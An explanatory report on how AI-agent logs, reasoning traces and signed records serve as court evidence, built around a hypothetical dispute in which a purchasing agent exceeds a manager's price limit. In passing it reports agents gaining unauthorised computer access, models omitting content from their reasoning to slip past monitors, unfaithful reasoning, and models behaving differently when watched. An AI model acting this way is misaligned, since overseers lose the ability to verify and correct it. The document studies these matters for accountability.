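Whether a log contains the disputed price often depends on a setting chosen months before the dispute. By default, software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions should not record the model's instructions, the user's messages or the model's outputs. A developer can choose to record this content in the trace, or to store it elsewhere and put a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends storing it elsewhere for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes. A buyer who exports such a trace also needs to save the content it refers to, because that content may later be deleted.

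The main platforms differ considerably in what they record:

| Record | Facts about the agent's activity | Message and tool content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted agents | Model responses, tool calls and helper agents | Tool arguments and available results, on by default for new sessions |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | Session events, including decisions to allow or deny a call | Tool inputs and results visible in the console |
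| Microsoft's Entra identity logs | Sign-ins and operations on the company's accounts | Not a full record of the agent's work |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | Agent, model, tool, time and errors | Off by default |

Microsoft's row describes an identity system, not an agent runtime, so it is not a fair measure of everything Microsoft can log. The conventions define labels for Amazon's and Google's AI services, Bedrock and Vertex AI. A customer that traces its own calls to those services in this format with the default settings will record metadata but not content. Any logs that Amazon or Google keeps are separate from the customer's traces.

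Even with content recording switched on, an OpenTelemetry trace may not match what the model received. Developers can shorten or filter messages, and can install code that changes them before the software records them. They may have good reasons, such as removing a customer's bank details. But an opponent could ask what else the code removed, so the buyer should keep a copy of the code as it was on the night of the order.

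TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions also have no field for recording a person's decision to approve an action, or for linking that decision to the action. It suggests that the conventions suit developers looking for faults better than compliance staff looking for proof of human oversight. Anthropic's platform fills this gap with an event for allowed and denied calls, but a customer that converts its records to the common format would need to add a custom field to keep that information.

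The conventions may improve. OpenTelemetry labels them as still in development, and its *Moved* announces that work on them continues in a separate repository. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the parameters of tool calls, which have a different structure every time. A court in 2030 will therefore need to know which version of the format the platform used in 2026.

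### Was it the agent or the person?

If the agent signs in as the purchasing manager, the buyer needs more than its identity log to show which of them changed the contract at 2 a.m. Other evidence could include the manager's testimony that she was asleep, or a matching tool call that the platform logged at the same second. That might be enough in this case, but it would be harder to tell her actions from the agent's if she had been working at her desk while it ran.

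Ezell and colleagues note that an agent's log may consist of snapshots of the pages it visited. If the agent and its user share a browser, these snapshots may not show which of them accepted a website's terms in an earlier session. The researchers recommend recording how the agent got access to each tool, for example through the user's credentials, the developer's credentials, or an account the agent created itself.

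The cleaner solution is to give each agent its own identity. *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Microsoft feature that does this for agents running on employees' computers, starting with the coding agents GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code. The company's sign-in records, which previously showed only the employee's account, can then show which agent asked for access. The feature is still in preview, and New York's financial regulator warned in the same week that firms may not always be able to tell a user's action from an agent's.

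Giving the agent its own identity would eliminate some explanations for the bracket order. If the sign-in log showed "purchasing-agent" changing the contract, the buyer could rule out someone using the manager's password, but not a thief using the agent's credentials. Robinson reports an FBI warning that attackers hijack "non-human identities" because their activity blends into normal business. The sign-in log also wouldn't contain the new price, so the buyer would still need the trace.

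A separate identity also does not show who gave the agent its task. Nian and colleagues' Attribution Completeness metric is the share of relevant actions for which the record contains the whole chain of responsibility. The mock log entry preserves only two of the four links from the ordering tool back to the manager, so the order scores zero. Aegis also leaves gaps in the chain because it records the immediate caller and the session but not everyone who delegated the task. The chain gets longer when agents pass work to other agents.

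Shah and Kathrotia describe one country's attempt to attach a legal person to every agent. Its national identity system links each agent to a verified owner but splits the link between two public agencies, so an investigator must legally compel both to identify the owner. Such a system could show who owns an agent, but not what the owner told it to do.

If the developer prepares in advance, it may be possible to determine later which agent wrote a passage. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82 and 87 percent of the text fragments correctly. With every agent identifier removed, however, attribution at the level of whole agents reached only 21 to 24 percent. That could guide an investigation but would be weak proof in court.

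Whether the agent or the manager changed the price may matter less in the dispute with the supplier, because both were acting for the buyer. It matters more if the buyer sues the vendor, because the vendor would have a strong defence if the manager had made the change herself.

### What silence in the log proves

Rule 803(7) may let the buyer use the missing entry to argue that nobody approved $11.40. How much this argument is worth depends on whether the platform would have recorded an approval if there had been one. Let p be the probability of an approval before anyone looks at the log, and c the probability that the platform would have logged it. Assuming that the platform never logs an approval that did not happen, Bayes' rule gives:

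```
P(approved | no entry) = p(1 - c) / [ p(1 - c) + (1 - p) ]
```

Suppose the probability of an approval, before checking the log, is p = 0.5. If the platform logs 99 percent of approvals, a missing entry lowers that probability to about 1 percent. If it logs 80 percent, the probability falls to about 17 percent. If it never logs approvals, the probability stays at 50 percent, because a missing entry is then not evidence either way.

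The relevant c is the coverage of approvals, not of all actions. A run with 99 logged tool calls and one unlogged approval has an ACR of 0.99, and a buyer who quoted that figure would badly mislead the court. Approvals are also especially likely to be missing from logs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely contained approvals and never timestamps, and the program flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

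Tool calls can also be missing from the log. To reduce costs, many companies keep only a sample of their traces, which OpenTelemetry's conventions allow. Under the conventions, developers should also add logging by hand for tools that the automatic software does not cover. If a developer forgets, the tool leaves no entries and nothing in the log reveals the omission, so an empty overnight log could mean either that the agent did nothing or that its tools were never connected to the log.

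Nian and colleagues treat the difference between "did not happen" and "not recorded" as an open problem, and suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help. For every order, the platform could record whether it asked for approval and what the answer was, or that its settings required none. The buyer could then rely on an explicit statement recorded that night. Numbering the steps, including approvals, would also help. The order in the mock entry is step 09, so the buyer should be able to produce entries for the eight earlier steps.

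If the platform did none of this, the buyer can still test whether it logs approvals. An engineer could run a trial order with the same settings, have a colleague approve it, and check whether an entry appears. One successful trial would show that the platform can log approvals, and a few dozen trials would give a rough estimate of c. The engineer would need to know that the vendor had not changed the software since November.

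The supplier has to meet the same standard. If the trace contains no message with a 5 percent limit, the supplier may argue that the manager never set one. The missing message supports that argument only if the platform was storing user messages. If it was not, the buyer would have to look for her instruction in its own purchasing application.

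## Whether tool-call metadata is enough without the model's reasoning

The dispute with the bracket supplier is mostly about what the agent ordered. If the buyer later sues the platform vendor, they will argue about why the agent accepted a price of $11.40 when its instructions allowed at most $10.50. A record that settles the first dispute may be of little use in the second.

### Three levels of record

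The most basic record contains only tool-call metadata. A fuller record adds content, meaning the text and data that the model and its tools sent and received. The fullest record also includes the reasoning trace. The table assumes each record is accurate and complete for its level.

| Question about the order | Metadata | Metadata and content | Metadata, content and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
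| Did the agent call the ordering service, and when? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What quantity and price did it send? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the manager set a 5 percent limit? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the text that the model received before ordering still contain the limit? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How did the model interpret the limit? | No | Only by inference | Possibly |
| Why did it exceed the limit? | No | Only by inference and testing | Possibly, but the stated reason may be wrong |

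Metadata is enough when the parties disagree only about whether something happened. If the supplier claimed that the agent had ordered twice, a complete log with one call to the ordering tool would refute the claim. If company policy banned purchases between midnight and 6 a.m., a purchase call's start time within those hours would alone prove a breach.

The delivered email and the supplier's order record can provide the missing price, but they would not show whether the model received the manager's limit.

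### Why actions and content often suffice

Contract law generally judges an agreement by what the parties said and did, not by what they privately thought. The supplier saw an email accepting $11.40 and an order for 5,000 brackets. A reasonable supplier would have understood these the same way whether the agent misread the limit or ignored it. The buyer's best defence is that it never authorised the agent to accept that price and that the supplier had no good reason to believe otherwise. The evidence for this is the manager's instruction, the agent's permissions and the companies' past dealings with each other.

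Nian and colleagues take a similar approach to audits. They want the record to cover the actions that matter to a policy, not "every latent model state." They focus on rules that a program can check from recorded fields, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. The manager's 5 percent limit is a rule of this kind. The price rose 14 percent, from $10.00 to $11.40, so an auditor doesn't need the model's reasoning to see that the increase exceeded the limit.

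Keeping the reasoning also creates legal risk. Failure First, an AI safety research project, sees no serious argument that reasoning traces from ordinary operations are exempt from discovery in US courts. A company that stores them should therefore expect its opponents in a lawsuit to read them. A sentence such as "this is over the limit but probably fine" would be damaging even if it had no effect on what the agent did. The company also can't safely delete stored traces once it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

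### Disputes about why

Suppose the supplier's list price had been $11.00 the month before. The manager told the agent to accept the current list price if the rise was no more than 5 percent, meaning a rise from the contract price of $10.00. The agent could have compared the current price of $11.40 with $11.00, found a rise of 3.6 percent and gone ahead. A content log might make it look as if the agent had ignored a clear limit. A reasoning trace that contained the 3.6 percent calculation would suggest that the instruction was ambiguous, which would help the vendor and hurt the buyer.

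Negligence claims depend partly on what a company knew or should have known. Failure First argues that a trace is relevant because it can establish what information was available inside the company's system at the time. If the agent had written "price is above the limit" before each of 40 earlier orders and nobody at the buyer had read the trace, a claimant could argue that the buyer should have noticed.

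Discrimination claims can depend on why a decision was made. If the manufacturer also uses an agent to shortlist job applicants, statistics on the agent's decisions may be enough to show that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group. It is harder to prove from outcomes that the agent rejected a particular woman because of her ethnicity, so a reasoning trace that mentioned her ethnicity would be important evidence.

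International guidance that followed a meeting of AI researchers and officials in Singapore in May 2026 recommends that developers of agents log reasoning traces alongside inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. It defines auditability as the principle that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions. The traces should cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The guidance is not binding, and it describes Google's approach to securing agents as including intermediate reasoning only where feasible.

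Experiments also support keeping the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning, or chain of thought, were substantially more effective in almost every setting than monitors given only its actions and final outputs. But the tested models are now about a year old, and proving what happened in court requires more than raising an alarm, which is all a monitor has to do.

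O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They begin with an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents worked for days to gain unauthorised access to computers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators could use a good log of actions to work out how agents got into a system like that. To prevent a repeat, they would also want to know what led the agents to try.

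### What customers can get today

Customers of hosted platforms mostly can't get the model's full reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says that any readable reasoning is a summary written by a different model, and that no display setting returns the raw text. Current models return no readable reasoning by default, so a customer has to turn summaries on before the run. The text that the buyer's engineer could read in the console for Anthropic's hosted agents is therefore probably a summary too.

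Each block of reasoning also comes with a signature field that contains the full text, encrypted with a key that Anthropic holds. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning text in logs from Anthropic's coding agent. McCanna adds that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full text, so a large customer should check its contract.

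The buyer should save the signatures anyway. Anthropic's servers decrypt them to continue a conversation, so a court could in principle require the company to decrypt the one that preceded the bracket order. Anthropic may no longer have the right key in 2030, however.

Summaries can also mislead. On several of Anthropic's current models, an agent can write a short progress update for the user before a tool call. With summaries turned on, a reader can't distinguish these updates from reasoning. The buyer's lawyer might mistake a note to the user, such as "Price confirmed, placing the order", for a step in the model's thinking.

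The GPT-5.5 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning. It provides summaries only on request, and customers may first have to verify their organisation. Customers can also request the reasoning in encrypted form, which lets those with zero data retention carry it from one request to the next. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most such work, so customers should check which of these options it supports.

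OpenAI also reports how many tokens, or units of text, the model used for reasoning. In one of its examples, reasoning takes up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, so the customer pays for the whole output but can read only about a seventh of it. The count is useful as evidence because it can show that the model reasoned even when the summary is empty. In the OpenAI forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault that left summaries empty on three models.

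*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI vendors offer, reported in May that Google's Vertex AI customers could view the model's thinking beside its response in a console. Anyone who wants to rely on that text would need to find out whether it is raw or summarised, and how to export it.

A company that needs the full text of a model's reasoning can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its open-weight models provide the raw reasoning for analysis and safety research. It advises developers not to show this text to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal confidential instructions.

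| Model or service | Reasoning available to the customer | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current models | Summary, and full text in encrypted form | Encrypted form only |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Summary, and full text in encrypted form | No readable text |
| Google's Vertex AI | Thinking displayed in a console | Not specified |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, run by the customer | Full text | Full text |

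### Does the text report what drove the action?

Even the full text of a model's reasoning is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the model's action. A 2025 Anthropic study tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Both models are long out of date, so the figures matter less now than the method.

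Failure First describes a larger study with 75,000 controlled trials, in which researchers inserted text into models' reasoning. The inserted text determined the models' answers, but the models made up other explanations for them. Failure First concludes that reasoning traces often rationalise an answer after the fact.

Incomplete reasoning can still expose misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommended more investment in monitoring models' reasoning. It accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning might be fragile. The evidence was still encouraging in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argued that models are easier to oversee when they can't easily control what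 they write in their reasoning.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

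One reason is that models can now do more without writing anything down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Checking whether $11.40 is more than 5 percent above $10.00 takes a person a few seconds, so a current model could probably notice that the price broke the limit and order anyway without mentioning the limit in its reasoning.

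AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. It tested them only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They studied how well models reason without writing and how well models control what they write, though they call both measures imperfect. Models that were better at predicting text before further training could do more without writing. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could give it more control over its reasoning text.

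*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm. Every failure it identifies in the literature violates at least one of these conditions. A litigant depends on more than these five, because the reasoning text must also survive until trial and may reach the court only as another model's summary.

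A trace is therefore better evidence when it mentions something than when it doesn't. A trace that contains the 3.6 percent calculation shows that the model had at least produced it before placing the order, but the model may have taken the limit into account even if the trace never mentions the limit.

### How a court might treat a reasoning trace

The hearsay rule probably won't exclude a raw trace, because no person wrote it. The buyer could easily offer the trace to show that the model generated certain words at 2:16 a.m., but would need more evidence to prove that those words explain the order. Failure First suggests that a party may need an expert to explain what a trace represents, and the faithfulness experiments would then be relevant to whether the judge accepts the expert's method.

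Failure First also argues that a trace is not evidence of intent, because AI systems have no intent that the law recognises. It expects claimants to compare traces to notes that a human decision-maker wrote at the time, and defendants to dismiss them as statistical artefacts. Traces seem weaker evidence than such notes, because the author of a note can be cross-examined. But defendants go too far if they mean that the text is irrelevant, because the model generates its later output partly from that text. The text may well have influenced the order even if it explains the order poorly.

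A summary faces a further objection under the rule on originals, because it is a different text from the reasoning it describes. Federal Rule 1004 allows other evidence of a document's contents if no available judicial process can obtain the original, but the supplier could reply that the buyer never tried to subpoena the vendor. The buyer could avoid this argument by offering the summary only to show what the platform displayed.

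The safest way to use a trace is as a lead to other evidence. Under the federal discovery rules, information doesn't have to be admissible to be discoverable, and lawyers can follow up a doubtful statement without showing it to a jury. After seeing the 3.6 percent calculation, the buyer's lawyers would check last month's price list, and after seeing a remark about the night-shift colleague, they would question that colleague.

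Investigators can also question the model. *Monitoring monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's evaluation, found that monitors did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and let the monitors read the model's reasoning behind its answers. Questioning is probably most useful soon after the event. Two years later, the vendor may have retired the model, and any explanation would be newly generated text rather than a recollection of the event.

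Jurors might believe the model's reasoning too readily, because a line such as "I know this is above the limit, but the renewal is urgent" reads like a confession. The judge could exclude the reasoning as unfairly prejudicial, or could admit it and instruct the jury that it might not describe how the model came to act. Judges may also consider what other proof is available, so a buyer with a good content log might find it harder to get the reasoning admitted.

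### Instructions, policy checks and approvals

Other records can provide more reliable evidence on many of the same questions. The most useful is probably a copy of the exact text the model received before it placed the order. If that text lacks the 5 percent limit, the model's reasoning hardly matters.

A policy check is a program, separate from the model, that compares a proposed action with a rule before the action goes ahead. Its log entry for the bracket contract might look like this:

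```
check:     max_price_rise
baseline:  10.00 (current contract)
proposed:  11.40
rise:      14.0%
limit:     5.0%
result:    blocked
```

This entry is a faithful explanation because the program used these numbers to reach its result. The check would also have prevented the dispute. If someone had wrongly set the baseline to last month's list price, the entry would contain 11.00 and 3.6 percent, making the misunderstanding easy to find.

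Nian and colleagues point out that tools that block actions as they happen don't typically let an auditor verify compliance from the record later. The buyer should therefore store the result of every check, including those the agent passed. Policy checks also work only for rules precise enough to program, such as "never pay more than 5 percent extra," and not for rules like "treat applicants fairly."

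When a person approves an agent's request, that person can later testify about it. If the night-shift colleague approved $11.40, the supplier's lawyer can ask why, and the jury can judge the answer. A platform could also require approvers to type a short reason, but someone who approves a hundred requests a night will probably type the same reason each time.

### Rerunning the agent

An expert can test a suspected cause of the agent's action by changing that cause and running the agent again. The expert would need a content log to restore the saved inputs and to build a stand-in for the ordering service that returns the same replies. The stand-in prevents the agent from buying more brackets during the test.

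Suppose the buyer has the manager's instruction and the tool results but can't tell whether the runtime dropped the limit before the model placed the order. The expert runs the agent 200 times with the limit and 200 times without it. The agent accepts $11.40 in 12 runs (6 percent) with the limit and in 196 runs (98 percent) without it.

```
likelihood ratio = P(accepts $11.40 | limit missing) / P(accepts $11.40 | limit present)
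                 = 0.98 / 0.06
                 = about 16
```

The agent's acceptance of $11.40 is thus about 16 times as likely if the limit was missing. If the two explanations seemed equally likely before the test, the probability that the limit was missing rises to about 94 percent.

The same method can test for discrimination. The expert changes only the detail that suggests an applicant's ethnicity and counts how often the decision changes. If the decision changes clearly more often than it does between identical runs, the detail mattered, even if the model's reasoning never mentioned it.

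All this assumes that the reruns behave like the original run, and they may not. According to Anthropic, requests to its current models fail if they change the randomness settings, so the expert can't reduce the randomness and has to measure it over many runs.

The original reasoning is also hard to hold constant, because it is part of the model's input at later steps. On Anthropic's newest models, changing the instructions or an earlier message makes every later block of reasoning fail a check, and the request may then return an error. An expert who removes the 5 percent limit therefore can't keep the rest of the reasoning from November 13 and has to let the model reason again. For some of these models, including Claude Fable 5.2, saved reasoning works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so the supplier's expert would need the buyer's cooperation to resume the run halfway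 through.

The agent may also behave differently in a test. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. If the stand-in ordering service looked artificial, the agent might respect the limit more often than it would on a real account. The 6 percent figure would then be too low and the likelihood ratio too high. So a rerun in which the agent obeys the limit is weaker evidence about the night of the order than one in which it repeats the mistake.

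## What an unsigned export loses in court

Most arguments about the bracket order depend on the exported log, including any based on an expert's rerun of the agent. If the file has no digital signature, the supplier's lawyer will point out that anyone working for the buyer could have edited it.

In a US federal court, that objection alone rarely keeps a record out. But if the export is unsigned, the buyer has to answer the objection with witnesses and other companies' records, which costs more and may persuade the jury less. Courts in England, the EU and China can also accept unsigned logs, although EU and Chinese rules make some sealed, timestamped or blockchain-stored records easier to prove. India is stricter, because a party there must normally file a certificate containing the record's hash.

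### Is an editable log worthless?

In *AI Agent Audit Trails*, Hepp (2026) claims that forensic auditors give an editable log an "Evidentiary Value of Zero" and calls such a record "legally worthless". Hepp names no auditor who uses the phrase and cites no court decision. The article appears on the website of OriginStamp, a blockchain-timestamping company that has a commercial reason to make these claims because it sells tamper-evident logging.

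Decades ago, US courts rejected the argument that computer records are untrustworthy simply because someone could have altered them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual*, an archived guide for prosecutors with cases up to 2009, collects the main decisions. In *United States v. Bonallo* (1988), an appeals court held that the mere possibility of altering computer data was "plainly insufficient to establish untrustworthiness." In *United States v. Glasser* (1985), another appeals court refused to require an "air-tight security system", because an opponent could then exclude almost any printout by showing that a better system was feasible. The same reasoning applies to signatures, because if courts excluded unsigned logs, the next opponent would object that a signed log had no independent timestamp.

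Without specific evidence of alteration, the possibility of tampering affects a record's weight, not its admissibility. Courts have recently accepted much rougher copies than a platform export. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* cites a 2025 appeals decision about a phone video of a laundromat's surveillance footage as an example of electronic evidence admitted without an expert. English law is at least as permissive. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Records Evidence*, the presumption that computers work properly also makes their records admissible.

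Hepp is right that a log is less convincing if an administrator can silently rewrite it, and the advice to store the log apart from the system it monitors is sound. But the article opens with a different problem. It describes an unnamed European bank that could not explain its credit decisions because routine maintenance had overwritten the logs. The bank needed a backup, because a blockchain timestamp would have preserved only a hash of the lost entries, which is no use without the entries themselves.

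### When tampering becomes a serious objection

In *United States v. Jackson*, a 2007 case in Nebraska, the judge excluded a word-processing document into which an undercover agent had cut and pasted his online chats with the defendant. The document was the only record left because the agent's computer had since been wiped. The agent testified that he had been careful, but a defence expert pointed to apparent errors and listed more reliable methods, including software that saves chats and a screen print.

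The U.S. Department of Justice considers *Jackson* inconsistent with other decisions because the defence showed only hypothetical errors. It cites *United States v. Gagliardi*, in which an appeals court accepted pasted chats after a participant vouched for them. The department isn't neutral, since prosecutors often offer this kind of evidence. It also notes in its manual that the *Jackson* judge found that the document omitted part of the conversation, which sounds like more than a hypothetical error.

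*United States v. Gogic*, the cocaine case with the decrypted messages, shows how an objection to authentication can grow as a case proceeds. In a January 2025 order, reproduced in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Goran Gogic*, the judge refused to exclude the message logs. French officials had sent them as spreadsheets, many of which contained only one side of a conversation, and the federal agent who received the files was going to authenticate them. The judge thought it too early to rule but encouraged prosecutors to address authentication before trial.

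By October, the defence had three experts ready to testify. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) quotes their claims that the spreadsheets were not the original data and that metadata showed they had been modified several times before the defence received them. This time the judge found the government's certificate inadequate. The certificate stated only that somebody had copied the files from a European "electronic storage medium", and prosecutors said they had no technical knowledge of how the data was captured and decrypted.

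If the supplier's lawyer argues only that spreadsheets are easy to edit, the buyer's engineer can answer by describing how she downloaded the file and where she kept it. She would have much more trouble answering evidence that someone had saved the file again on November 27, that step 05 was missing, and that the buyer had since deleted the session from the platform. The buyer should therefore keep the original export unchanged and archive the session, so that the supplier can ask for a second download and compare the two.

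### What a hash certificate proves

Federal Rule 902(14) gives the buyer an easy way to show that nobody changed the file after the download. It covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. A qualified person certifies that she compared the copy with the original using a reliable method of digital identification, and the other side gets the same notice as under Rule 902(13). The notes to U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* explain that people ordinarily do this by comparing hashes, though the rule allows other methods.

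For the bracket log, the comparison might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
hash of the file downloaded on November 20 = b81c
hash of the exhibit offered at trial       = b81c
```

The engineer can certify the match without coming to court.

The certificate does not establish that the downloaded file was accurate. If one of the vendor's engineers had changed the price in the stored trace on November 15, the buyer's engineer would have downloaded the altered price five days later, and both hashes would still match. U.S. Courts gives the example of a defendant who accepts that prosecutors copied his hard drive correctly but argues that someone else put the files there.

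An export from a hosted platform is harder to verify than a copy of a seized hard drive. An investigator can hash the drive and the copy to check that they match. A platform usually stores a trace as database records and builds the export file when the customer asks for it, so there may be no original file to compare with. The customer can prove that its exhibit matches the file it downloaded, but only the vendor could prove that the file matches the database. A vendor that published a hash with each export would at least show what it had sent.

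The buyer also needs to record the first hash somewhere it can't be changed later. If the engineer keeps b81c only in her own notes, the supplier can suggest that she edited the file and computed a new hash. She could email the hash, which reveals nothing about the file's contents, to the supplier's lawyer on the day of the download, or have an independent authority timestamp it.

### Laws that reward signing or hashing

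Some laws go further than Rule 902(14) and tell a court what it may presume about a signed or hashed record.

| Law | Condition | Effect | Does an ordinary platform log meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Rule 902(14) | A qualified person certifies that a copy matches its source | No witness needed to authenticate the copy | Only after somebody hashes the export |
| EU, qualified electronic seal | An organisation seals the data using a qualified certificate and an approved device | The court presumes that the data are intact and their stated origin is correct | No |
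| EU, qualified timestamp | A qualified provider binds the data to an accurate time | The court presumes that the time is accurate and the data are intact | No, but a customer can add one to an export |
| EU, qualified electronic ledger | A qualified provider runs a ledger that reveals any change | The court presumes that the records are intact and in the right order | No |
| China, 2021 rules for online litigation | A party stored the data on a blockchain, and a technical check finds a match | The court may find that nobody altered the data after storage | No |
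| India, 2023 evidence act | The person in charge of the system and an expert sign a certificate that includes a hash | The court can admit the electronic record | Only with the certificate |
| Vermont blockchain statute | A qualified person swears to how and when a blockchain registered the record | No witness needed, and the court presumes that the record and its date are authentic | No |

The three EU rules come from eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services. An electronic seal works like a digital signature but belongs to an organisation instead of a person. Under the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, courts also cannot reject a seal or timestamp solely because it is electronic or not "qualified". An ordinary signature from the vendor is therefore still admissible, but the party offering it has to prove what a court would have presumed for a qualified one.

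A provider is qualified only if a national supervisor has approved it, so signing logs well does not by itself qualify an agent platform. A European buyer could send the hash of its export to a qualified timestamping service on November 20. The court would then presume that the file had not changed since that date, though the supplier could try to rebut this. For cases that take years, EUR-Lex also lists qualified preservation services, which must be able to keep a qualified signature trustworthy after its technology becomes outdated.

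The ledger rule is of limited use for agent logs. Better Regulation's *Article 45k Legal effects of electronic ledgers* (2024) gives the presumption only to qualified ledgers, and Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) requires one or more qualified providers to create and manage them. No particular person or company manages a public blockchain such as Ethereum, so hashes that a recorder posts there probably don't qualify. They are still admissible, and an expert can explain them.

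Under rules that China's Supreme People's Court issued in 2021, a successful technical check covers data only from the time they were stored on a blockchain. If the opponent gives reasons to think that the data were already false when stored, the court looks at how they were generated, whether a notary or other third party witnessed them, and whether related records agree. If the party offering the data can't explain their origin and nothing else corroborates them, the court will not accept them as genuine. A vendor would therefore gain little by putting a false trace on a blockchain.

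Vermont's statute makes a similar distinction more explicitly. Its presumptions don't cover whether a record's contents are true, so registering a mistaken entry would not make it proof of what the agent ordered. The statute can help a record qualify as a business record, unless the circumstances suggest the record is untrustworthy.

India's Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence act in force since July 2024, is the only law in the table under which a missing hash can make a log inadmissible. The certificate form has one part for the party and another for an expert, and both must state the hash and the algorithm that produced it. The buyer can wait to compute the hash until it prepares the file for court, so the rule mainly protects the record against changes after that point. For a hosted log, the harder requirement is probably the signature of someone in charge of the computer or the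 relevant activity, because that person may work for the vendor. In a 2020 ruling on the previous evidence act, India's Supreme Court said that a party who can't obtain the certificate may ask the court to order its production.

### What Amazon CloudTrail signs

Amazon offers one of the better-documented examples of a cloud company signing its logs. CloudTrail records activity in a customer's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes an option that makes these records tamper-evident. CloudTrail hashes each log file it delivers. Every hour it also creates a digest file that lists the hour's log files with their hashes, and signs it:

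```
digest for 02:00-03:00 = names and hashes of the hour's log files
                         + signature of the previous digest
signature              = Sign( Amazon's secret key, digest )
```

If the bracket order were recorded in one of these log files and the buyer's administrator changed it, the file would no longer match the hash in the digest. The administrator could edit the digest too, but could not sign the new version because Amazon holds the key. If the administrator deleted the log file, the digest would still list its name. Customers can also use the digests to show that CloudTrail delivered no log files in a given period.

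Log file integrity validation has to be on before the events in question. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, Amazon's web console turns it on by default for new trails, the settings that control where CloudTrail delivers its logs, but a developer who creates a trail from the command line has to request it. The customer also has to run a command to check for changed or deleted files, and AWS notes that this command checks only log files listed in a digest.

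A signed log may still omit what an agent did. Amazon's platform for hosting agents, Bedrock AgentCore, has a gateway through which agents can call tools. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* separates management events, such as creating or deleting a gateway, from data events, which include the agent's calls. CloudTrail keeps 90 days of management events automatically, but customers have to enable data events and pay extra for them. A buyer who had not done so before November 13 might have an intact, correctly signed CloudTrail log that doesn't record the order.

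Even with data events enabled, the contents may be missing. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*, which Amazon wrote for a preview release of the platform, includes a sample entry for a successful tool call. Shortened and reformatted, it reads:

```
time:       2025-07-14 02:14:42 UTC
operation:  tools/call
tool:       SmithyTarget___ListTables
arguments:  REDACTED
error:      false
result:     REDACTED
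status:     200
```

Amazon removes the arguments and results for security reasons, so a signed entry like this would contain no more information about the price and quantity of the brackets than an unsigned metadata log. If the buyer stored the price in another log, the CloudTrail signature would not cover it.

The entry may not name the agent clearly. The gateway identifies callers by details in their access tokens, and AWS recommends using a random identifier in the token instead of personal information such as an email address. The buyer would need to keep a separate list of which identifier belonged to the purchasing agent. AWS also warns that, for a related service that gives agents access to Amazon's own tools, the tool names in CloudTrail may differ from those the user's software displays and the log entries are in no particular order. A lawyer who read the entries in file order could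 easily get the sequence of events wrong.

Amazon can also sign saved search results, which are close to an export. AWS's *Validate CloudTrail Lake saved query results* describes the hashes and signatures provided when a customer searches its stored events and saves the results. These protect the results from later edits, but the customer chooses the search. A customer that searched only for successful calls would get a correctly signed file that left out every refusal and error.

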